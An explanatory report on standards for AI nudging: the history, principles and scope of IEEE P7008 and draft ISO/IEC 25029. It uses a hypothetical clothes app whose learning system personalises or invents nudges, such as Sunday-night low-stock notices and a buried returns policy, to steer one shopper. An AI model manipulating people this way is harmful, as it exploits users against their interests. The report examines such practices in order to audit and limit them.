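# Standards for ethical nudging by AI systems: IEEE P7008 and the CEN-CENELEC work that became ISO/IEC 25029

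## Nudges, AI-enhanced nudges and how standards are made

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, and so is a website that ticks a box in advance. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments and companies have since applied it in areas including pensions and organ donation. An AI system in an app can now decide which nudge a person sees, when they see it and what happens if they ignore it.

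Two standards projects have tried to set out how organisations should design, assess and monitor AI systems that nudge people. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, began the first, P7008, in 2017. The second started in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and became a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25029. Anyone applying either text or judging whether a company has applied it needs some grounding in behavioural science and standards procedure. The hardest case for both projects is the personalised sequence, in which a system picks a series of nudges for one person and adapts it to that person's responses.

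### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein use the term choice architecture for the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. They define a nudge as any part of that architecture that predictably changes behaviour while leaving every option open and economic incentives roughly unchanged. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, quotes a further condition from their work, that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". A default that takes six screens to undo fails this condition, even though the user can still refuse it.

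Organ donation is the textbook example. In an opt-in country nobody is a donor until they register, while in an opt-out country every eligible adult is a donor until they object. People can change their status under either system, and no money is involved. Yet *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that put registration rates in opt-out countries at about six times those elsewhere. This is partly because a default looks like a recommendation and takes no effort to accept, and partly because the choice is unpleasant and many people would rather avoid it.

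It is less clear whether the default also produces more transplants. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and data over time, and found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out, with the default as one cause among many. Güntürkün's team then compared changes in donor numbers in six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with changes in 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people a year, but the increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.213). Living donors, whom the policy did not target, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Using surveys and experiments, the team traced part of that fall to a belief that opt-out had already solved the shortage. Comparing changes before and after the switch isolates the policy's effect better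 than simply comparing countries, but the study included only six countries that switched, three of them during the pandemic.

Later data from two of those countries support the same conclusion. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that in England and the Netherlands, fewer than half of families agreed to donation when the default was the only basis for consent. Family consent in England fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, though a government-commissioned evaluation judged that the new law was unlikely to be the cause. In the Netherlands, where every adult now has an entry in the register, the share of potential donors who had registered a refusal rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. In the preface to their 2021 edition, Thaler and Sunstein complain that readers keep crediting them with support for presumed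 consent, which they oppose.

So the default clearly changes what the register records, but has much less effect on what happens in the hospital. The same problem can arise in any app. A company that judges a nudge by the ticks or clicks it produces may miss that the outcome they were meant to lead to barely changed, or that a related behaviour got worse.

Organ donation also shows how nudges differ from other kinds of influence. A law that compelled people to donate would be coercion, a payment to donors would be an incentive, and a leaflet arguing for donation, which readers could weigh and reject, would be rational persuasion. The boundaries are not always this clear. Speed humps are often cited as nudges, but Mills doubts that they qualify, because a driver who ignores one may damage the car, which is a real cost. In a shopping app, a personal discount is an incentive because it changes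 the price, while a banner that draws attention to a discount open to everyone is closer to a nudge.

Manipulation is harder to separate from nudging. Philosophers have defined it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated March 2026) reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Some nudges only make information easier to understand, while others work through bias. For example, some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures describe the same risk. Defenders of nudging reply that a surgeon has to mention one figure first and a canteen has to put something at eye level, so choosing deliberately can be no worse than choosing by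 accident. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a passenger on a packed train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. It shows that a deliberate act can be wrong even when some influence is inevitable, but it doesn't establish which deliberate framings are wrong, so a committee writing a rule about manipulative nudges has no settled test to use.

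A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices against their interests. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. The working definition in the OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022), a report for consumer-protection officials, covers business practices that use digital choice architecture to "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". Its categories include forced registration and hidden charges, which are not nudges, as well as countdown timers, nagging and visual tricks with buttons. A preselected option can be a nudge or a dark pattern, depending on whose interest it serves and how honestly. The report also found that mild patterns such as preselection may work as well as aggressive ones, and that the harm to consumers is often difficult or impossible to measure, both of which matter to anyone writing a standard.

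### Four types, from a single nudge to a system that makes its own

A digital nudge is a nudge that human designers build into an interface, such as a button, a colour, a sound, a vibration or the filter on a news feed. An AI-enhanced nudge is a digital nudge that an AI system selects, orders, times or generates. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023), a proposal for auditing social media and video games, divides each group in two, giving four types. An app that sells clothes, for example, could use each type in turn.

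At first, the app's designers preselect express delivery at checkout, and the shopper can switch to standard delivery with one tap. This is the first type, a single nudge made by designers.

Next, the designers write a series of messages, known in the framework as a funnel, for people who abandon a full basket. Everyone gets the same messages in the same order: a reminder after one day, a note after three days about how many other people bought the coat, and a low-stock notice after five. The designers chose this order for a reason they could explain to an auditor.

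Then the company puts forty messages into a library and lets a learning system choose among them. The system finds that one shopper ignores reminders but tends to buy after a low-stock notice late on a Sunday evening, so it sends her more of those notices. She receives a personalised sequence, which an AI system assembled from nudges people had designed, without any person deciding on the series. In the framework's terms, the logic has changed from causal to statistical, because the designers relied on a theory of why their funnel would work, whereas the system relies on a record of what preceded a sale.

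Finally, the company lets the system work without the library. To increase sales, the system rewrites the messages, reorders the products, changes the colours and keeps whatever sells more. It may find that this shopper buys more when the returns policy is further down the page. No designer created that nudge, and quite possibly nobody at the company thinks of it as one. The framework accounts for systems that nudge as a by-product of pursuing another goal. A company could then say in good faith that it had designed no nudges, even though its app was using them.

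The classification is useful because the evidence an auditor needs differs from one type to the next. An auditor can find the preselected delivery option by opening the app, and the basket messages by reading the designers' flow chart. But an auditor could approve all forty messages in the library without learning which ones a given shopper received, or how often. With self-generated nudges, there may be no list to read. According to the framework in 2023, few standards could deal with personalised sequences. It also acknowledged that its definitions might look arbitrary and that nobody had yet tried the audit in practice. The four types are therefore best treated as a working vocabulary, and a real app will often contain several of them.

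The legal scholar Yeung (2016) had already named the adaptive kind of nudging in *‘Hypernudge’*. She used the word for nudging that uses large amounts of data to keep reshaping a person's choices in real time. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle, with Google Maps, which works out a new route from live traffic data whenever the driver ignores the old one.

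Mills later argued that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback, rather than a special type of nudge. Personalisation alone does not make a hypernudge. Mills's example is a programme that texted American school students about their financial aid applications, with different messages for those who had not started, were halfway through or had finished. A short script did all of this. Under the four-type scheme, it is still a sequence made by designers, because people decided in advance which message went with each stage.

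### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document that sets out what a product or organisation must do and how others can check that it does. Interested parties agree on the content by consensus. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them.

In a standard, the verb determines how binding a sentence is. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Suppose that, under a standard, the clothes company *shall* keep a record of every nudge in its app and *should* consult a psychologist about them. The company would fail to conform if it kept no record, but could still conform if it never consulted a psychologist. Whole clauses and annexes are also labelled normative if they set out what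 conformity involves, or informative if they only explain. Readers can therefore tell little from a table of contents about what a standard requires, since a section headed "Risk assessment" might contain ten requirements or a page of advice.

Standards also differ in what they require. A performance standard requires a result, such as a helmet withstanding a blow of a given force. A process standard requires activities, such as assessing the risk, recording the decision and monitoring what happens afterwards. For the clothes app, a process standard might require the company to assess each new message for possible harm before sending it. A performance standard might require that no more than one shopper in a hundred ends up with a purchase they say they never wanted. Two companies could both fully meet the process requirement and release very different apps, because each would judge for itself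 how much harm was acceptable.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard has to focus mainly on process. It can require risk management, documentation and human oversight from everyone, but it cannot set one threshold for every use, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and sector-specific standards for numerical thresholds. Nudging fits their argument because they class the potential for manipulation among the properties that depend on context and that testers have to examine through scenarios rather than a single score. But if the harm is also as hard to measure as the OECD found with dark patterns, sector-specific standards may be able to set few such thresholds for nudging.

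Checks are also hard to repeat. A standard assumes that two competent testers who follow the same method will get about the same result, but many AI systems give different outputs from the same input, and the clothes app also treats each shopper differently on purpose. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to define an acceptable range of variation and require stability within it. This is a sensible aim, but for a personalised sequence somebody must first decide what should stay stable.

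### How a draft becomes a standard

Standards bodies have their own procedures, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* lists stages common to all of them. The first is a proposal, which has to show that the work is necessary. The stage a text has reached determines how far anyone can rely on it.

At the IEEE, the proposal is a Project Authorization Request (PAR), which sets the project's title, scope, purpose and need. A committee called NesCom reviews it and advises the Standards Board of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) on whether to approve it. An approved PAR lasts four years. The "P" in a number such as P7008 marks a project rather than a finished standard. After approval, a working group writes the draft. According to IEEE SA (2022), drafting typically takes from six months to more than three years, and the ballot takes another six months to a year or more.

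The voters in that ballot are individuals or organisations with an interest in the subject, and they need not have helped to write the text. The draft needs at least 75% approval. Even if it reaches that level, the group must consider every negative vote that comes with a comment (IEEE, 2023). The group revises the text and sends it round again, and the sample workflow in IEEE SA's *IEEE-SA Working Group Chair Quick Reference Guide* allows for several such rounds. A second committee, RevCom, then recommends whether the Standards Board should approve the draft. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, RevCom has to be satisfied that the project followed the rules and that the ballot shows consensus. Approval is therefore evidence of agreement and due procedure, but not that the standard reduces harm when applied. The published standard stays active for ten years, after which the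 IEEE either revises it or moves it to an inactive list.

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies. ISO publishes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), as ISO/IEC standards. Members first vote on a proposal for a new project. Experts then prepare working drafts, which may lead to a committee draft. The responsible committee comments on this draft until it agrees on the technical content. The committee stage is optional, so some texts skip it (ISO, 2020).

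That next stage is the Draft International Standard, or DIS. ISO sends it to all its member bodies, which have three months to collect national comments and vote. Countries that participate in the committee have to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of those countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee then works through the comments and, unless the text can go straight to publication, issues a final draft for one more vote. A project can also end without producing a standard, and ISO has codes for those that stop at the drafting or committee stage. A DIS is therefore a complete text that ISO's members have been asked to criticise. A company that builds its procedures around one takes a risk, because a single comment can lead to a requirement ("shall") becoming a recommendation ("should").

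CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, can write their own standards or adopt them from ISO and IEC. According to Bisconti and Galisai, the Vienna Agreement lets the European and international bodies work in parallel. The same draft can serve both, but it also needs European approval. The national bodies comment and vote on it in an enquiry, then hold a formal vote. If they approve it, the ISO/IEC text also becomes a European standard. Bisconti and Galisai favour this route wherever a global text already covers the subject, with separate European wording where EU law imposes a duty that has no global counterpart.

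Adoption in Europe does not by itself tie a standard to any law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and the EU has cited in its Official Journal in support of a particular law. Those who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

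## IEEE P7008: the project and what its draft asks for

The IEEE approved P7008 on 15 June 2017. In the PAR, IEEE SA's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the applicants planned a first ballot for December 2018 and submission to RevCom in August 2019. They expected about thirty people to take part, with the computer scientist Laurence Devillers as chair, and knew of no other standard or project with a similar scope. The IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society sponsored the work, which helps to explain why robots feature so heavily in the project even though it applies just as well to shopping apps.

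P7008 belongs to the IEEE's 7000 series on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. An IEEE announcement from November 2017, carried by IP-Watch (2017), linked the series to *Ethically Aligned Design*, an IEEE publication that encourages engineers to put ethics and human wellbeing first. The series now includes a recommended practice on AI that imitates empathy, approved in February 2026 (IEEE SA, 2026). The standard most similar to P7008 is IEEE 7007-2021, which also covers ethically driven robotics. StandICT.eu's *IEEE Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems*, an entry in a European catalogue of standards, says that IEEE 7007-2021 provides concepts, definitions, axioms and use cases for robot designers. IEEE 7007 became a standard four years after the IEEE approved the P7008 project, but P7008 is still a draft.

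### Nine years of drafting

In 2021 members of the working group said they had nearly finished writing the standard and invited specialists in AI and robotics law to join them. The PAR was due to expire at the end of that year. In December 2023, IEEE SA (2023) recorded an extension to 31 December 2025. The IEEE must also have granted an earlier extension, or the project would have lapsed before then. In December 2025, IEEE SA (2025) listed another extension, to 31 December 2026, with one committee member abstaining.

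Neither record includes a reason for the delay. Groups that want more time do have to explain why. One group within IEEE 802, the committee behind Ethernet, reported on its form that it had been through 17 significant drafts and resolved more than 4,500 comments. The IEEE has published nothing comparable for P7008, so blaming the delay on disagreements about ethics or a shortage of volunteers would be a guess. *22-Sep_2021 IEEE-SA NesCom Recommendations* (Jeong and Nam, 2021) lists extensions for two other projects in the series, P7002 on data privacy and P7003 on algorithmic bias.

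In August 2026 the IEEE still listed P7008 as an active PAR, now with Sean Dougherty as chair. There is no public record of a ballot. P7008 is missing from the new standards that IEEE SA approved in February 2026, and from its lists for March, for May and June, and for June to September. It needs approval or another extension by the end of 2026. Eighteen other projects were extended to the same date in December 2025, and at least seven of them had become approved standards by mid-September 2026. The IEEE does close projects. In December 2023 its Standards Board dealt with a list of more than thirty for administrative withdrawal.

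The IEEE's own pages are a better source for checking a supplier's claims than StandICT.eu's catalogue, which marks P7008 as "Published" but leaves the publication date blank. The IEEE has not yet published the standard, so no company can conform to a published version. A supplier might cite the catalogue entry in good faith, but it can say at most that it followed a particular draft, and it should say which one.

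### What the project counts as a nudge

The 2017 project authorization request (PAR) defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This definition omits Thaler and Sunstein's two conditions, that every option stays open and that incentives hardly change. A leaflet that argues for organ donation would usually be called rational persuasion, but it would count as a nudge here because it is an overt suggestion. Many dark patterns would also count because they are hidden manipulations.

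Because the definition is broad, a company can't escape the standard by arguing that a feature is too manipulative, or too open, to be a nudge. But the definition doesn't separate acceptable nudges from unacceptable ones, so the rest of the standard has to. The philosopher John Sullins took up this question in a 2020 talk, *Ethical Nudging of Users While They Interact with Robots*, when he was co-chair of the working group. He set out to describe the moral harm that badly designed robot nudges can do and then to justify certain kinds of nudges as permissible.

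Including emotions also widens the scope. Suppose a companion robot looks sad whenever its owner reaches for the off switch. If she still turns it off every time, her behaviour hasn't changed, but the sad look was meant to affect how she feels. A definition based on choices would probably exclude this case.

The words "designed" and "user" may also make the definition too narrow. In the clothes app, the system moved the returns policy further down the page without anyone designing that change. An auditor could reply that it is enough that the company designed the system to increase sales, but the wording leaves this open to dispute. "User" may leave out people who never chose to use a machine but are still influenced by it, such as passers-by.

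### From a catalogue of nudges to a file of evidence

The applicants originally planned mainly to describe and classify nudges. The standard would contain a "delineation of typical nudges", both existing and possible. It would also define the functions of nudging systems and relate them to benefits such as health and wellbeing, allowing for differences between users' cultures. The stated purpose was to let engineers and ethicists communicate precisely and to develop systems in accordance with "worldwide Ethics and Moral theories". Under this plan, P7008 would have resembled IEEE 7007, which provides a shared vocabulary for people from different fields.

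Members of the group later described its task differently. Soon after joining, Nallur wrote in *IEEE P7008 Standard* that there is clearly no standard system of ethics that everyone accepts. The committee was therefore specifying a design process that would require any company whose intelligent systems use nudges to confront its ethical choices explicitly. His example of a nudge was the pre-ticked consent box that people leave alone because the text beside it is dull or hard to follow. He added that an algorithm could learn which kinds of nudge work on a particular person and show that person only those.

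According to *Wanted*, a call for new members from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the finished standard would describe current and potential nudging techniques and provide a method for making ethical decisions transparently, assessing the risks and evaluating the effects after deployment. The society based the method on respect for informed, non-coerced choice. The systems it had in mind may choose whom to nudge, vary the means for each person and learn from what works. This comes very close to a personalised sequence of nudges, so the group's plans included the hardest case.

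The IEEE changed its public description of P7008 in the summer of 2026. On 8 June, IEEE SA's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* still carried the 2017 scope. By 20 August, IEEE SA had retitled the page *IEEE Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging* and replaced the text. In the new description, the standard offers organisations processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means", and requires them to produce "specific artifacts as evidence" that they have taken adequate steps to prevent and reduce harm. The description no longer mentions a catalogue or defines a nudge, though the draft itself may still do both.

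The 2017 scope may still be the official one, with the new wording taken from the draft. The PAR fixes a project's scope, and no amended PAR for P7008 appears in the IEEE's approvals for December 2025 or in its 2026 lists up to September.

The two versions would require quite different work from someone applying the standard. With a catalogue, the clothes company would compare each feature of its app with the list, and an outsider with a phone could do much of the same check. The weakness is that lists go out of date, and a system that generates its own nudges will eventually produce one that isn't listed. A company could then claim that anything missing from the catalogue was allowed.

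Requiring artefacts makes a company keep evidence of its own work. The IEEE has not said publicly what the artefacts are. If, hypothetically, they included a written risk assessment and a record of monitoring, an auditor would first ask for both. A company with neither would fail, however harmless its app. Once both were produced, the harder question would be whether the steps they describe were adequate. The answer would depend on how the standard defines "adequate" and who decides. If the company decides, a careless firm with tidy paperwork could pass. If the standard sets criteria, the committee has to agree on some of the ethical questions that, according to Nallur, the process was meant to leave to each company.

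The new approach suits adaptive systems better in one respect, because monitoring and evaluation continue after release. Unlike a file prepared before launch, records made while the clothes app is running could show which messages each shopper received, if the standard requires the company to keep individual records and not only averages.

The word "adaptively" may also narrow what the standard covers. A delivery option that the app preselects for everybody is not adaptive, and neither is Nallur's pre-ticked box if every visitor sees the same one. Both count as nudges under the 2017 definition, but a company could argue that the 2026 description excludes them. Until the IEEE publishes the text, a company preparing for the standard would be safer assuming that it covers simple defaults.

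### Four principles in two settings

The working group's members gave their fullest public account of the ethics behind P7008 on a 2021 poster, which set out four principles. Beneficence makes increased human wellbeing the main measure of a nudge's success. Transparency means that users know the system will nudge them, and that it is possible to disclose who is behind the nudge. Under the human rights principle, designers must not build nudges that infringe those rights, and must show due diligence of the kind described in the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Explicit contract means that designers accept a formal code of ethics or a contract that refers to P7008, and that users opt in and give explicit consent through a licence.

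The members gave two examples alongside these principles but did not work through how the principles would apply to them. Applying the principles to the examples shows how much they leave to the judgment of whoever uses them.

The first example is about gendered language. In German, the noun for someone's occupation changes with that person's gender, and chatbots and healthcare robots can repeat stereotypes such as the male engineer and the female housekeeper. The members imagined a phone keyboard that suggests a gender-neutral noun by default but lets the writer pick another. They also imagined a robot that talks to students about careers and mentions those that people of the student's gender don't typically choose somewhat more often than it otherwise would.

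The keyboard easily satisfies most of the principles. The phone can explain the feature during set-up, name the company responsible and ask whether the owner wants it. The members identified obstruction of free expression as the ethical challenge. But a writer who can still type any word has lost little, unless the keyboard keeps changing the word back.

Beneficence is harder to apply. The nudge acts on the writer, but the people who gain from less stereotyped language are mostly readers, and the principle does not settle whether their wellbeing counts. The members said they aimed to raise awareness of stereotypes and encourage neutral words where appropriate, neither of which measures wellbeing. They also acknowledged that a neutral noun is sometimes wrong in context and that it is hard to detect whether the nudges have any effect. A company could count accepted suggestions, but that would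 not show whether the nudges benefited anyone, just as counting registered donors does not show how many transplants took place.

The nudge is also likely to do less good the more strictly the company requires consent under explicit contract. People who switch the feature on will tend to be those who already care about neutral language, and those whose habits it was meant to change can decline.

The careers robot has the same aim but is a harder case. It nudges by shifting probabilities, so any one conversation looks like an ordinary chat about jobs. A student could discover the nudge only by comparing many conversations, including other people's. Transparency would require someone to tell her beforehand, and she might then discount what the robot said. A later section covers how well disclosure and consent work in practice. If the students are children, it is also unclear who should accept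 the licence.

The robot has to treat students differently by gender to counteract the effects of gender. Designers could cite human rights either to reject this as discrimination or to defend it as a remedy for discrimination. Beneficence doesn't settle the matter either, because a girl who wants to be a nurse will hear more about engineering, and it could be years before anyone knows whether that left her better off.

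In the second example, from the COVID-19 pandemic, police officers remotely operate a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to encourage people in parks to keep their distance and wear masks. The robot costs about $75,000 and carries cameras and speakers. The company's founder, Marc Raibert, said that in Singapore the robot only informed and encouraged people, while a human nearby could do any enforcing. The members noted that Singaporeans had largely tolerated the robot but that it had been poorly received in New York, and they asked whether the technology violated civil liberties.

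The strongest defence of the robot is beneficence, because if infections fall, the people it addresses benefit along with everyone else. The right measure would be infections, though, not how many people put on a mask as the robot walked by. The members themselves listed whether small robots could increase compliance at all as an open question.

The talking robot dog only half satisfies the transparency principle. Nobody could overlook it, but a person in the park may not know whether it belongs to the police, the city or a private contractor. Since the principle says only that the identity of those responsible *can* be disclosed, a notice on a website might be enough. The cameras also raise questions about privacy, which is a human rights concern. The UN document makes companies responsible for human rights due diligence. The manufacturer could carry it out, but a police force makes the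 decisions that matter most here.

The principle of explicit contract can't be satisfied in this setting. A person walking through a park has no licence agreement to accept and no way to opt in, and someone who has ignored the advice about masks is unlikely to volunteer for reminders. The robot's designers could still sign a code of ethics, but that wouldn't mean the people they want to influence had consented. Taken literally, the principle forbids the project, even though beneficence may favour it. The members did not rank the principles or mention any exceptions for public health.

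P7008 may also not cover the robot. The definition refers to influencing "a user", but the robot's users, in the ordinary sense, are the officers who operate it. The 2026 description is about autonomous and intelligent systems that influence people adaptively and subtly, and a remotely operated machine with a loudspeaker does not obviously qualify. The robot's advice may also feel more like an order than a suggestion when an officer is standing nearby.

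The process that Nallur described would deal with such conflicts by making the organisation write down its decision. One police force might put public health first and use the robot, while another might insist on consent and not use it. Both could presumably produce the required artefacts. Written reasons are useful because residents or a court can challenge them. But an auditor working from the four principles alone could establish only that each force had considered consent, not which had decided correctly.

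## The CEN-CENELEC project and its move to ISO/IEC 25029

In 2023 Laurence Devillers, the first chair of P7008, was also co-chair of the European project on nudging and convenor of Working Group 4 (WG 4), the part of JTC 21 that deals with the foundational and societal aspects of AI. *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Osimanti and colleagues, 2023) includes her account of the work alongside those of other experts who had received grants from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that pays Europeans to take part in standards committees. Devillers mentioned a collaboration with the IEEE on nudging but did not describe it, and there is no public evidence that the two projects shared any text.

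The European project has since overtaken P7008 and produced a full draft, which went out to ISO's members for comment and a vote in the summer of 2026.

### A false start in Europe

The project began with a proposal to JTC 21, document N 148. BSI, the UK's national standards body, invited public comments on it on a web page titled *AI-enhanced Nudging*. The page is undated, but the copy at the AI Standards Hub has a 2022 copyright notice.

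Under the proposal, a company would assess the risks of its own system before release, design it to meet the standard's criteria and build in warnings for users. After release, the company would monitor the system, and a community of stakeholders would help judge whether people could trust it. The standard also had to specify how much risk could remain when a company released a nudging system. The proposers wanted consumers, workers and NGOs to be able to rely on the standard as well, to protect people's free will.

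Genorma's online standards catalogue entry, *AI-enhanced nudging*, lists the original European work item as deleted on 24 October 2022 and gives no reason. The work seems to have continued. Enrico Panai, the AI ethicist who edited the draft, told StandICT.eu that he chaired a meeting every two weeks and attended JTC 21's plenary in Brussels in January, presumably in 2023 given the dates of his grant.

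The project restarted on 13 March 2023, according to *AI-enhanced nudging*, a project record from DIN, Germany's national standards body. The record gives the same scope as the deleted item, so the committee still wanted the same standard, whatever caused the deletion.

In September 2023 the drafters were still working on the text, and much of their effort was going into use cases that would test the approach. Devillers planned to add one with Deutsche Telekom about nudging in chatbots. Panai thought there was a very high risk that general-purpose AI would unintentionally generate "nudges or sets of nudges" that changed people's behaviour against their own interests. So the European drafters, like the P7008 group, were considering series of nudges as well as single ones.

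The project appears under more than one number, so searching for only one may miss some records. DIN lists the 2023 work item as JT021006 and its successor as JT021046. StandICT.eu's profile page *Enrico Panai* lists a third number, JT021003, which could be the item that Genorma lists as deleted, or a mistake.

### The move to ISO/IEC

By early 2024 Panai was making plans for work at ISO, which appeared in a second report, *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2023). He wanted more European experts to support the draft at ISO and to "preserve the original core philosophy of the draft". He had reason for concern, because countries outside Europe can comment and vote on an ISO text. *Following the Fellows* has March 2023 on its cover, but that date must be wrong, because the report covers a call for applications that opened in May 2023. Its repository entry, StandICT.eu's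 *Open Call 1 Impact Report* (2024), gives a publication date of 12 March 2024.

ISO and IEC registered the project as ISO/IEC 25029 on 20 April 2024, the date listed in both Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The project went to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI.

In September 2024, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the EU's AI Act jointly with ISO/IEC. For nudging, the committee accepted the trade it had refused for those two standards, giving up some European control over the wording in exchange for an international standard that can reach companies everywhere.

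The European side then had to approve working in parallel, so that one text could go through both systems. BSI's undated *New Work Item Proposal* page invited comments on a "re-ballot" for this purpose. The vote probably took place before 4 December 2024, when work item JT021046 began, according to DIN. The Serbian standards body, ISS, lists the same date for the acceptance of its matching project. Another DIN record for JT021046 has a start date of 25 March 2025, possibly because it covers the future German edition.

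SC 42's members had until 31 October 2025 to vote and comment on the committee draft, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*. ISS lists the Draft International Standard (DIS) as registered on 10 April 2026. Its separate entry for the Serbian edition gives a later date, 27 April, for the decision to advance the committee draft to a DIS.

The public comment period ran from June to September 2026, but each country set its own dates:

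| Country and record | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, ELOT | 18 June | 7 August |
| Serbia, ISS | 18 June | 17 August |
| Lithuania, LSD | 26 June | 21 August |
| Germany, European text, DIN | 3 July | 3 September |
| Germany, ISO/IEC text, DIN | not listed | 7 September |

The early deadlines make sense because a national body must combine the comments it receives into a single national position before it votes. Companies had about 50 days to comment on the European text in Greece and about 62 in Germany.

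The result of the DIS vote is not public. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* still lists the draft in the enquiry phase, and the newest entry in DIN's project record in November 2026 was the German edition of the draft, dated August 2026. If the vote succeeded, the committee still has to work through the comments, and the European bodies have to hold their own formal vote.

A supplier who cites ISO/IEC 25029 today is therefore citing a draft, and the committee may already have changed the wording. Catalogues can mislead readers about this, as they do with P7008. BSI labels *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging* (2026) "Standard", "Current" and "Published" in its online shop, with the date 15 June 2026. Only the letters "DC" (draft for comment) in the document number show that it is a draft.

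### The committees and the editor

Two groups share responsibility for the text. WG 4 of JTC 21, which had 93 registered members in 2023, is still responsible in Europe, and WG 3 of SC 42, which works on trustworthiness, is responsible internationally. National committees, ART/1 in the UK and a DIN group on AI applications in Germany, follow the draft and collect comments on it. A company that wants to change a clause would normally start with its national committee.

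On the European side, Panai was editor of the nudging task force in 2023, and by the time of the March 2024 report he was also co-convenor of WG 4. He said he had brought consumer, trade union and children's rights organisations into the drafting, and had taken part in WG 3 of SC 42, the group that now has the international text. This does not establish that he edits the ISO/IEC version. The sources are grant recipients' own accounts of EU-funded work, so they are better evidence of who held which post than of how much influence anyone had.

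They do give some idea of the "core philosophy" that Panai wanted to protect. He described his method as using "distributed morality mechanisms on multi-agent systems". Distributed morality is the idea that many small actions, none harmful on its own, can together cause harm. In the clothes app, reminders and low-stock notices might each be harmless but together push a shopper into buying things she did not want. Panai also stressed that a nudge can cause harm even when its designers intend it to be neutral, particularly once a system personalises the content.

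Panai told StandICT.eu that part of the European work ran in parallel with the 2023 audit framework on children. The framework's central term, ethical neutrality, also appears in the headings of the DIS, so at least some of the original vocabulary survived the move to ISO/IEC. But because the two texts developed side by side, their shared use of the term is not independent support for it.

### What changed in the scope

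A scope statement sets out what a standard covers and what it is for. The one in the JTC 21 proposal is much longer than the abstract of the DIS:

| | JTC 21 proposal, BSI | DIS abstract, ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Basic content | Definitions, concepts and guidelines | The same |
| Aim | To support existing laws and help industry follow the relevant standards, guidelines and processes | To help organisations handle these nudges in line with existing AI standards |
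| Subject | AI-enhanced nudges, a subcategory of digital nudges | The same |
| Limits of the law | EU rules exist but are hard to enforce against subtle, widespread nudges | Not mentioned |
| Examples | Use cases | The same |
| Design | Requirements for responsible design | Guidelines and requirements for responsible design |
| Processes and indicators | Both by industry and sector and by application and technology | Horizontal processes and indicators, with vertical examples |
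| Checking | Methods for self-assessment and third-party audits | Not mentioned |
| Exclusion | Nudges that people design and build into deterministic systems | Not mentioned |

The scope became shorter when the project moved to ISO/IEC, before the later rounds of comments. Genorma's entry already had the shorter scope when the international project was at its first stage. BSI's page for the re-ballot still had the original, so the European and international sides of the project may have worked from different descriptions for a time. By December 2024 the European record also had the shorter version.

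According to the original scope, AI-enhanced nudges work at such a fine level of detail that they are "difficult to be regulated by hard law or hard ethics". The proposal did not define hard ethics, but the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term for the moral principles that shape the law, in contrast to soft ethics, which guides what organisations do beyond complying with it. The proposal gave the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as examples of laws that are difficult to enforce. Enforcement would be hard in the case of the clothes app because a regulator could examine a low-stock notice, find it accurate and never learn that the system sends it to one particular shopper every Sunday night.

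Removing this passage makes little difference to implementers, because it explained why a standard was needed and set no requirements. Singling out two EU laws would also have looked odd in an international standard. But the original aim of supporting existing legislation was dropped too, and EVS's *Artificial intelligence*, the Estonian entry for the draft, lists no directive or regulation that the draft supports. A European company can't assume that following the draft would help it comply with either law.

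According to the abstract, the new standard will align with existing AI standards, which could save work for a company that already follows some of them. If its current risk assessment and record-keeping fit the new requirements, the company can cover nudges under procedures its staff already know instead of building a separate system. But a general AI risk procedure may treat a shopping app as one system with one set of risks, and miss what happens to an individual shopper over several weeks.

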